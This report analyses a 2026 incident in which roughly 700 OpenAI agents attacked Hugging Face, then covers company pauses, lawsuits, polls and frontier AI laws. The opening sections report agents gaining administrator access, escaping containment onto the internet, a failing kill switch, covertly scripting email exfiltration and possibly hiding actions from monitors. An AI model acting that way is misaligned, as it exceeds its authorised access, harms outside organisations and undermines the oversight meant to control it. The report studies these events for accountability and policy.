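OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study what its agents had done. Three researchers spent six days at the company and read the agents' private reasoning. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), concludes that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had believed that only one or two agents were involved.

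The investigation made the incident look much worse, and OpenAI let the researchers publish their findings. The visit was originally planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the researchers back twice. On the first return visit, they could ask how their data had been put together and run more experiments. On the second, OpenAI gave them a fuller set of records because they had pointed out that theirs was incomplete. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments.

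OpenAI still decided what the researchers could investigate. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent another attack. The outside report therefore explains in detail why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but it can't establish why staff let the June test continue or whether the new safeguards are good enough. For those questions the public has to rely on OpenAI's account, which METR did not see before publication and was not asked to check.

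OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the outside report. The researchers said that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted that they had considered whether a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their findings, and there is no sign that they hid anything serious. But an investigator with a legal right to enter would not have to consider how a report might affect future invitations.

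In October, METR and Redwood disclosed that a later, deeper review of OpenAI's defences had found several weaknesses in its internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it relies on in practice. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

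### Were the pauses real, and have they ended?

Both companies stopped some of their work after the incidents, and nearly all of it had restarted by early December. One delay at Anthropic, which began only in November, was still in effect.

| Company | What it stopped or delayed | How long |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Part of the training of models meant for release | Two weeks, over by 18 August |
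| **OpenAI** | Its largest planned run of the same kind of training | Until 28 August |
| **OpenAI** | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| **OpenAI** | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | A later version came out on 17 November |
| **Anthropic** | Some hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| **Anthropic** | The first stage of training its next flagship model | At least six weeks, until January |

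OpenAI's first pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI acknowledges that the pause did not stop all of its research. It used the time to strengthen its test environments and extend its monitoring. On 26 August it said its largest training run remained on hold while it gathered more evidence that the model would behave well. It restarted the run two days later, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

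Another reason for OpenAI's August pause was early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic had just said its own models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards it had set out in a 186-page report. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so it was an awkward time for OpenAI to slow down without a promise from its main rival to do the same.

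OpenAI paused training for two weeks, which a company in the simplest economic model of a race would not do. But the delay was small, smaller-scale training continued, and a second attack during preparations for a share sale could have been disastrous. OpenAI says the pause was very costly, though it has given no total. Experts who spoke to Fortune estimated the computing cost of investigating the attack at $4 million to $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026), which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. The lost research time probably cost it much more.

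The new safeguards did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get onto the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed too. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models again. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments, and they succeeded. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's admission that some agents had reached "the live internet" and found ways to communicate. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October.

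The second pause led OpenAI to find real dangers, but it also showed how much the company had missed during the first. OpenAI alone decided when its defences were good enough for it to restart.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because releasing a finished model brings in money straight away. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) explains that the model had not reliably kept to what its users authorised. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on 17 November, so customers waited only weeks for a new model. If OpenAI had fixed the problem by then, the safety tests worked as they should.

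The next day OpenAI disclosed another incident from a few weeks earlier. An agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* quotes OpenAI's safety report, in which the company tentatively attributes the incident to training meant to make models resist malicious instructions. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting a harmless near miss. But if it is right about the cause, some of its safety training may create new dangers.

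Anthropic's summer pause lasted several weeks and covered hacking tests by outsiders and some of its riskier training environments. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay, which moved pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to working on safety, security and compliance, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller research projects continued. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if security had not improved enough by January.

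Mowshowitz had read Anthropic's prospectus as meaning that the company would not slow down alone. The delay is some evidence against that reading, but it is short, and nobody outside the company can yet say how far it will set back the next model. Amodei himself argued in the same essay that voluntary measures were not enough and that only a law could make every company comply.

### Investigations and a lawsuit

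American officials were already investigating the companies before the second escape. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

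A coalition of state attorneys general went further, demanding more openness from OpenAI and accusing it of failing to test and deploy its technology responsibly. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model as "released", although the one mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The mistake matters because a law that applied only once a model went on sale would not have covered any of the attack.

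On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He had approved the company's reorganisation a year earlier, on terms that included commitments on safety and security. He makes two claims:

- OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems.
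- Its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers a considerable number of people, and the risk outweighs any benefit to society.

Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would pay only $200,000. The court could count violations differently, but an order to make changes is likely to matter more to OpenAI than a penalty of that size.

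Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. The warnings in May and June support his claim that the attack was predictable. They are weaker evidence for his claim about the culture, because tired or badly informed staff could make the same mistake at a company that cared a great deal about safety. He would need internal documents showing that OpenAI restarted the tests to save time or money.

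OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI is right that other developers have had similar incidents, but that doesn't explain why its own staff let a test continue after the alert in June. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

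OpenAI itself supplied much of the evidence against it. It told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Most of these incidents may not have involved an attack on anyone. A company that had never looked for such incidents would have had nothing to report. If mainly the companies that look hardest get sued, others will learn not to look, unless a law makes all of them report.

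### Responsible companies, or companies that need supervision?

Defenders can say that the companies behaved much better than most businesses do after an accident. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, opened its records to critical outsiders and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Anthropic disclosed its own breaches. No regulator ordered either company to pause, but OpenAI quarantined the model behind the attack and paused work on others, and Anthropic later delayed a major model without an emergency forcing it to.

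This account is hard to reconcile with what happened before the attack. A company that put safety first would not have left its most dangerous tests unmonitored, or restarted them two days after finding that agents had taken over one of its systems. The account also doesn't explain why OpenAI kept its own response out of the first outside investigation. There may have been an innocent reason, such as lack of time while its own inquiry was still going on, but the public needed an outside check on that response more than on anything else.

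Critics can explain those facts by saying that the companies were in a hurry, that their containment was weak, and that the public heard about some incidents months later, mostly in the companies' own words. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November that OpenAI had lost control of a large part of its computing infrastructure. OpenAI acknowledges that agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters, a group of linked computers.

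But OpenAI paused when its main rival saw no need to, gave investigators more data when they asked for it, and reported scripts that never ran, all of which is hard to explain if it cared only about getting ahead. Fear of lawsuits and regulators may explain some of this, but it explains the first report and the August pause less convincingly, because both came before most of the official investigations were public. OpenAI also went public about the Hugging Face case within a day of learning that its agents were responsible, so it is hard to call that disclosure late.

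Both accounts fit the evidence better if they apply to different periods. OpenAI was careless while it thought its agents were only a technical nuisance, and fairly open once it knew they had hurt someone. That is a reason to trust its motives more than its judgement. It is also a reason for supervision even if nobody at the company is dishonest, because staff who apparently saw no emergency made the worst decision.

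Supervision would not necessarily have prevented the attack. An inspector who arrived in August would have been too late, and a duty to report serious incidents might not have helped in June, when the staff on call didn't think they had a serious incident. A rule requiring monitoring in every hacking test would have been more likely to prevent it, as would a rule requiring staff to stop a test whenever agents got onto the internet without permission.

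OpenAI has since adopted something close to both. It now monitors all training and testing in which its more powerful models use software tools. When the monitors raise the most serious kind of alert, staff are supposed to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. These rules are sensible and would probably have stopped the agents in July, but OpenAI is still free to change them.

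## Who distrusts the companies, and how much?

Most Americans distrusted AI companies well before the public heard about the break-ins. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in February that 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Anthropic (2026) found in its own late-2025 survey that only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

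The break-ins may have added to this distrust, but the polls don't show a big jump. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, barely changed from March. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that in polls by Reuters and Ipsos, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a change small enough that it could be chance.

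Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) comes from a yearly survey with Bentley University. For *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), Verasight asked people who should decide when the government and a company disagree. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* covers a second Reuters/Ipsos poll, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* covers one by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. Pew surveyed people in 25 countries in 2025, and Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne did so in 47 with the accounting firm KPMG.

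| Poll | When | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne/KPMG | Nov 2024–Jan 2025 | More than 48,000 people in 47 countries | Does AI need regulation? | 70% yes |
| Pew's international survey | Spring 2025 | Adults in 25 countries | Do you trust your own country to regulate AI effectively? | 55% yes in the median country |
| Anthropic | Nov–Dec 2025 | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over | Whom do you trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used? | AI companies 15%, federal government 20%, independent experts 43% |
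| Pew Research Center | 17–23 Feb 2026 | 5,119 US adults | How confident are you in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and in the government to regulate it effectively? | Little or no confidence: companies 59%, government 67% |
| Gallup and Bentley | 2026 | US adults | How much do you trust businesses to use AI responsibly? | 27% a lot or some |
| Verasight | 18–19 June 2026 | 1,690 US adults | Who should have the final say in a dispute over safety? | Government 49%, companies 16%, not sure 35% |
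| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | Ended 20 Sept 2026 | 1,277 US adults | Is it more important to develop AI safely or to stay ahead of other countries? | Safely 73%, ahead 23% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 Sept 2026 | 1,202 US adults | How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | 24% a lot or some, 74% little or none |
| The same poll | | | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development? | 86% yes, 9% no |
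| Reuters/Ipsos, in CNA | Ended 5 Oct 2026 | Registered US voters | Has the Trump administration taken the risks of AI seriously enough? | 57% no |
| AP-NORC, in Los Angeles Times | Oct 2026 | US adults | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

### Trust in whom, and to do what?

These polls asked about different people and companies. Quinnipiac asked about the leaders of AI companies, so its respondents may have been thinking of Sam Altman or Elon Musk. Nearly half (45%) did not trust those leaders at all. Gallup asked about businesses that use AI, which include banks and supermarkets with chatbots on their websites. Gallup's 27% is close to Quinnipiac's 24%, but we can learn little from it about trust in frontier developers.

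In Gallup's surveys, trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 23% in 2024 and 31% in 2025, then slipped. Among adults under 30, it fell from 30% to 20% in one year.

Trust also depends on what the companies are being trusted to do. Letting a company make decisions takes more trust than using its products, and Anthropic, which asked who should make decisions, got the lowest figure here, 15%. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Americans who should determine how very advanced AI develops, technology companies came fourth, behind national regulators and two kinds of scientific organisation. The Institute campaigns against the companies, but Anthropic's respondents also preferred independent experts to companies by a wide margin. Anthropic's result is more believable because it embarrasses the company, although it also supports the company's calls for regulation.

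People can want companies to take responsibility without trusting them. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports a Fox News poll from May in which 54% of voters said the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility for addressing AI regulation, and 51% said the same of the federal government. Voters could choose both, and some may have meant that the industry should fix the problems it caused.

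### Few people trust the government either

Pew's respondents had even less confidence in the government than in the companies. In Anthropic's survey, the federal government did better than the companies, but only by five points. About four in ten Americans trust neither party on AI, according to the AP-NORC poll.

In 2026, Americans mostly faulted the government for regulating AI too little rather than too much. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in June and July that 68% of Americans thought the government had done too little, and 8% too much. Among Republicans, the figures were 58% and 9%. A third of Republicans in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll said the administration had not taken the risks seriously enough, even though their own party held the White House.

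Party loyalty still affects the answers a good deal. In 2024, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats told Pew that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under President Trump, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats said so. Many people were evidently judging whoever was in power, and their answers may change again if the other party wins the White House.

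Opinions of the companies have also become partisan. In 2024, Republicans and Democrats were almost equally sceptical, at 60% and 59%. Two years later, the share had fallen to 53% among Republicans and risen to 65% among Democrats, leaving the national average unchanged at 59%. Trump's support for the industry is a plausible cause, though Pew didn't ask people why they had changed their minds.

In Pew's international survey, 44% of Americans trusted their own country to regulate AI, below the median of 55% across the countries surveyed. Trust ranged from 22% in Greece to 89% in India. These differences probably reflect how people feel about their governments in general as much as how they feel about AI.

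### Does distrust explain the support for rules?

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) interprets its own September poll as showing that doubts about the companies lead to a wider call for government restrictions. That explanation is plausible, but both opinions could be common without one causing the other. To test it, we need to know whether people who trust the companies want fewer rules.

The best evidence is in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, which describes a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. In the survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred speed. Among those who wanted rules, 30% trusted AI to make fair decisions, compared with 56% of those who preferred speed.

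This link is weaker than it looks, because very few people wanted speed. Out of 100 Americans, 80 wanted rules and about 31 trusted AI, with 24 in both groups. Trust made hardly any difference to whether people wanted rules, since roughly 77% of those who trusted AI did (24 out of 31), compared with 81% of everyone else (56 out of 69). The survey measured trust in AI itself, though, and people may think differently about the companies.

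In Quinnipiac's poll, at least four in ten of the respondents who trusted the companies' leaders also wanted them to meet independent safety standards, and the true share is probably much higher. Only 14% of all respondents opposed such standards or had no opinion, while 24% trusted the leaders. Even if everyone in that 14% trusted the leaders, another 10% of respondents trusted them and still wanted standards.

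Anthropic looked at people who use AI every day both at work and at home. They trusted AI companies more than the general public did, but 74% of them wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% overall. These figures don't settle whether trusting the companies reduces support for regulation, because the daily users also trusted the government more, which may have raised their support and hidden the effect.

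Young people don't fit the simple explanation well either. Gallup found that adults under 30 trust businesses with AI least, but in the Fox News poll they were the least likely to put protecting the public ahead of innovation (66%, compared with 88% of voters aged 65 and over). Annenberg, however, found them slightly more likely than older people to say that the government had done too little.

Distrust probably makes some people want stricter rules, but most people would want rules anyway. If that is right, the companies could win back a lot of trust and public support for regulation would not fall much.

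However, people may want different rules from the ones legislators are writing for frontier models. When Anthropic asked about eight areas, a majority wanted more than a minimal government role only in privacy and child safety. Job losses were the most common fear, and more people worried about criminals using AI than about AI "going rogue". About eight in ten Americans did tell AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but a poll that finds majority support for AI regulation doesn't show that people support a specific law such as SB 53.

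### How firm are these opinions?

Hardly anyone is against safety, so a question that mentions only safety will get very high support. Questions that also mention a drawback are more informative. Support stays high when the drawback is slower progress, at 86% in Quinnipiac's poll and 80% in Gallup's.

Concern about competition with China complicates these answers. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% put safety ahead of innovation, but 69% also thought it important to stay ahead of China, and Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) notes that it is unclear which they would put first. CBS News found that most Americans wanted to slow AI down and also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. The United States could do both only if China slowed down too. The September Reuters/Ipsos poll made people choose, and they chose safety by about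 three to one. But the alternative was staying ahead of the rest of the world, which may sound less urgent than staying ahead of China.

Small changes in wording also affect poll results. CBS News reported that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. In the Quinnipiac poll a week later, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. Public opinion hadn't changed much in a week, but a stop that ends after a safety check is much easier to support than one that might last for ever.

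Many people also have no settled opinion. In Verasight's poll, 89% supported making companies publish their safety tests and 11% opposed it, but "not sure" wasn't an available answer. On questions where people could say they were unsure, many did. Thirty-three per cent couldn't say whose interests the industry's own proposals for regulation served (43% said mainly the companies'), and 56% said they didn't know enough about it when asked whether they trusted Anthropic or the government more to judge if a particular model was safe.

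Annenberg questioned the same 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, and scored how closely their two answers matched. A score of 0 means that the first answer doesn't help predict the second, and 1 means that it predicts the second perfectly. Opinions on AI's effect on the country scored 0.64 and opinions on building data centres nearby scored 0.55, so quite a few people had changed their answers. Annenberg gives no such score for regulation, but the share who thought the government had done too little rose only slightly, from 65% to 68%.

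Opposition to local data centres, by contrast, rose from 49% to 61%. People may change their minds faster about things that affect their own electricity bills. None of the questions about safety rules measured whether people would accept a more expensive or weaker chatbot, and opponents of a bill would certainly bring that up. Support of 80% or more could fall a long way and still be a majority, but it may not survive a well-funded campaign against a particular law.

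### Warnings from inside the companies

Some employees of frontier AI developers are worried too, and they have seen how the companies work, which most of the public has not. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, and six signed anonymously.

The signatories wrote that the companies knew a great deal about what their models could do, how good their safeguards were and how likely various harms were, but had only weak duties to tell governments. Confidentiality agreements stopped employees from telling the public. Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. Some AI laws now protect such employees. The signatories asked the companies to stop banning criticism,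 to set up an anonymous way for staff to warn the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who went public after other methods had failed.

One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI that year because he believed it wasn't behaving responsibly, according to CNA. OpenAI had been asking people who left to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their shares. Kokotajlo refused, though his shares made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the demand in May 2024, after journalists reported it.

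Employees published another letter in July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, whose title suggests a different concern, the speed of development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave an essay nearly the same title that September, so an Anthropic employee who asks for a slower pace isn't necessarily disagreeing with him.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly in early September, warning that AI could wipe out humanity. He left before he had earned the right to all his shares. His colleague Evan Hubinger echoed the warning and put the chance of this happening within ten years at more than 10%, The Straits Times reports. Hubinger was still at Anthropic, so people with similar fears and information can evidently disagree about whether to stay. A resignation is therefore evidence of what a person thinks they can achieve inside the company, as well as of the danger.

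Employees' testimony is most valuable when it concerns things they have seen. They may know whether managers cut a test short, whether a safety team got the computers it was promised, or what a model did before outsiders had access to it. The public learned that OpenAI had not kept its promise to its superalignment team because people who knew the work talked. But Hubinger's 10% estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity is an informed guess about the future, and outside researchers without access to secret models can make such guesses too.

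The people who speak out aren't typical employees. Many safety researchers joined these companies because they already feared AI, so their fear may not come from what they saw there. People who resign may be angry about other things, and some go on to careers that benefit from public warnings. Giving up shares is good evidence that somebody is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong.

Employees who stay have reasons to keep quiet. Their shares may be worth millions, and they need their managers' goodwill. When more than 700 OpenAI employees demanded Sam Altman's return in 2023, many of them stood to make money from a planned share sale that his dismissal had put in doubt. They may also have thought he was a good chief executive. We therefore can't infer what most of the companies' thousands of employees think from thirteen signatures or from the silence of the rest.

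## How did distrust become law, and what do the laws require?

In 2024, when most Americans already distrusted AI companies, California's governor vetoed what would have been the first American law on frontier AI safety. The European Union had adopted binding rules a few months earlier. Three American states have since passed laws, all milder than the vetoed bill.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

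State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, known as SB 1047. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have needed a way to switch their models off and would have had to give their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if their models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the bill would also have required yearly outside audits. OpenAI and other large technology companies fought it, and eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical".

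In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it imposed strict standards on a large model even when people used it for something trivial, and he wanted rules based on better evidence.

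A year later Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53. It also covers only models trained with a very large amount of computation, so his objection to SB 1047's scope applies to it almost equally well. The bigger change was that SB 53 requires less of companies, with no compulsory audits, no off switch and no new state board to oversee developers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Newsom signed only after Wiener had softened the bill to overcome industry resistance. The burden on companies therefore probably mattered more to Newsom than he admitted in his veto message. But SB 53 does make the state review the law's definitions every year, which partly meets his concern that a fixed threshold would go out of date.

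### "Trust but verify"

Between the two bills, Newsom asked three scholars to lead a study of how California should govern AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who ran the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They published a draft in March 2025 and, after public comments, the final version in June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) based its advice on the motto "trust but verify", which Ronald Reagan made famous in arms talks with the Soviet Union.

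The idea is that companies should design their own precautions, since they know their systems best, but should have to publish what they do, so that other people can check. Bommasani and colleagues recommended several ways of checking:

- Employees who report dangers should have legal protection.
- Independent researchers should be able to test models without fear of being sued.
- Companies should report harmful incidents to the government, much as drug makers report side effects.

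They took no position on any particular bill, but argued that policy should draw on simulations, technical analysis and the history of other industries, as well as on past harm. That approach answered Newsom's demand for evidence and would let the state act before a disaster.

California's legislature copied several of the experts' principles into the opening findings of SB 53 almost word for word. The experts had named three "key instruments" for making the industry more transparent: whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and sharing information with the public. The bill's text in AGORA keeps the rest of that sentence but omits third-party evaluations. The law requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any.

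California lawmakers dropped the proposed off-switch requirement in stages. In 2025 an Assembly committee amended SB 53 so that developers would only have to disclose whether they had an off switch, according to a California Assembly analysis. The final law doesn't require even that disclosure. The committee also wanted to count any company with more than $100 million in yearly revenue as a large developer, but the final law raised the threshold to $500 million.

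### Why legislators began with disclosure

Any legislature that regulates a new technology has to decide how long to wait for evidence. If it acts early, it may impose rules that turn out to be useless or harmful and are hard to repeal. If it waits until the danger is clear, people may already have been hurt. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma" and describes SB 53 as a way of easing it. A disclosure law costs companies little and produces the evidence that legislators need before they can write stricter rules.

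A hypothetical example shows why this is attractive. Suppose a legislature thinks there is a 20% chance that a new kind of model is dangerous. A strict rule would cost the economy $10 billion whether or not the danger is real, and would prevent $40 billion of harm if it is. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $8 billion (20% of $40 billion), which is $2 billion less than the cost of the rule, so the legislature should wait.

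A disclosure law that costs $100 million and always reveals the danger in time is far better than either, because the legislature then passes the strict rule only if it is needed. The expected cost is $2.1 billion. If the disclosures reveal a danger only half the time, the expected cost is $5.1 billion, still a clear improvement. But if companies don't have to report the events that matter, the legislature learns nothing and the expected cost is $8.1 billion, slightly more than with no law.

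How well a disclosure-first law works depends on what it requires companies to disclose and whether legislators act on that information before harm occurs. It is hard to count on any legislature to act that early.

Ziosi and her co-authors are not neutral judges of this approach, because some of them also worked on the 2025 report and Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic. But *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, also calls compulsory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

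### Was distrust the reason?

SB 53's findings contain one plain statement of distrust, that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. The Assembly text of New York's law, on the New York State Senate's website, repeats this almost exactly, so the two states did not arrive at the reason independently. Both legislatures also credited the major developers for publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. They doubted that every company would continue to do so, but did not accuse the leading companies of bad faith.

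The prohibitions in these laws are better evidence of distrust. California and New York both ban developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and California also bans them from silencing safety staff. Legislators probably added these rules because they thought some companies might lie or punish employees for speaking out.

Distrust does not explain the timing of the laws, because Pew found it just as common in 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, as in early 2026, after he had signed SB 53. The break-ins can't explain the state laws either. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, New York's governor signed the final version of her state's law in March 2026, and Illinois's governor signed his state's law in early July, about two weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

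The lack of a federal law was at least as important. In 2024 Newsom wrote that a California-only approach might be justified, "especially absent federal action by Congress". When he signed SB 53, he said California could shape AI policy elsewhere, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed her state's law even though the White House had just ordered action against state AI laws, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

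The legislators also wanted to help the industry. Newsom's office announced that SB 53 "builds public trust" in AI, according to *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. People who trust AI will use it more, and California is home, by Newsom's count, to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so distrust was partly an economic problem for him.

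Consumer protection explains much less of the frontier laws, which are about catastrophes. New York protects ordinary users through other laws. One requires companion chatbots to remind people that they are talking to a machine, and another, signed in October 2026, restricts chatbots that manipulate children, according to The Paypers.

Electoral advantage is harder to rule out as a motive. Wiener ran for Congress in 2026 and campaigned on AI safety. But he wrote SB 1047 two years earlier, when powerful members of his own party opposed it. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also supported him with hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Mission Local, so he was not simply running against the companies. In Illinois the law had sponsors from both parties, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* labels it "broadly bipartisan", so neither party could expect to gain much by claiming it.

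Distrust probably helped more modestly, by making it safer for legislators to support a mild safety law when most voters were sceptical of the companies. The industry still got the laws made milder in both New York and California. New York's original act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the final version cut these limits to $1 million and $3 million, closer to California's.

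The break-ins have since led Newsom to revive parts of the bill he had vetoed, which two years of steady public distrust had not persuaded him to do. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he did so in September 2026 by ordering new safety rules.

### Europe's more direct answer to self-regulation

European lawmakers considered self-regulation and rejected it. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act mainly covered particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and included little on general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the European Parliament added duties for the companies that develop such models. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy, worried about holding back European developers such as Mistral, proposed replacing these duties with what they called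 "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Negotiators agreed on binding duties the following month.

Here too, lawmakers had motives besides distrust. In the Act's first recital, they list its purposes as creating a single set of rules for the European market, promoting the use of "human centric and trustworthy" AI, and protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Union regulates toys and medical devices for similar reasons, without assuming that their manufacturers are dishonest.

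Codes of conduct still exist, but in a changed form. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, which explains in detail how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Mistral, which never published the safety framework it had promised in Seoul, now has to give one to the Commission.

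### The four laws compared

The table covers the European Union's rules for general-purpose models and the three American laws that deal with frontier safety as a whole. New York's law is the RAISE Act, and Illinois' is SB 315.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered?** | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; safety duties normally start at 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | As in California, if the model is developed, deployed or operated in New York | Frontier developers; most duties apply only to large ones |
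| **What must they publish?** | A summary of the training data; detailed safety documents go to the Commission | A safety framework and a report on each new model | As in California | As in California, plus information from audits |
| **Who hears about incidents?** | The Commission's AI Office | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
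| **How soon?** | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| **Are whistleblowers protected?** | Yes, under a general EU law | Yes, but mainly safety staff | Not in this act; a general state law applies | Yes |
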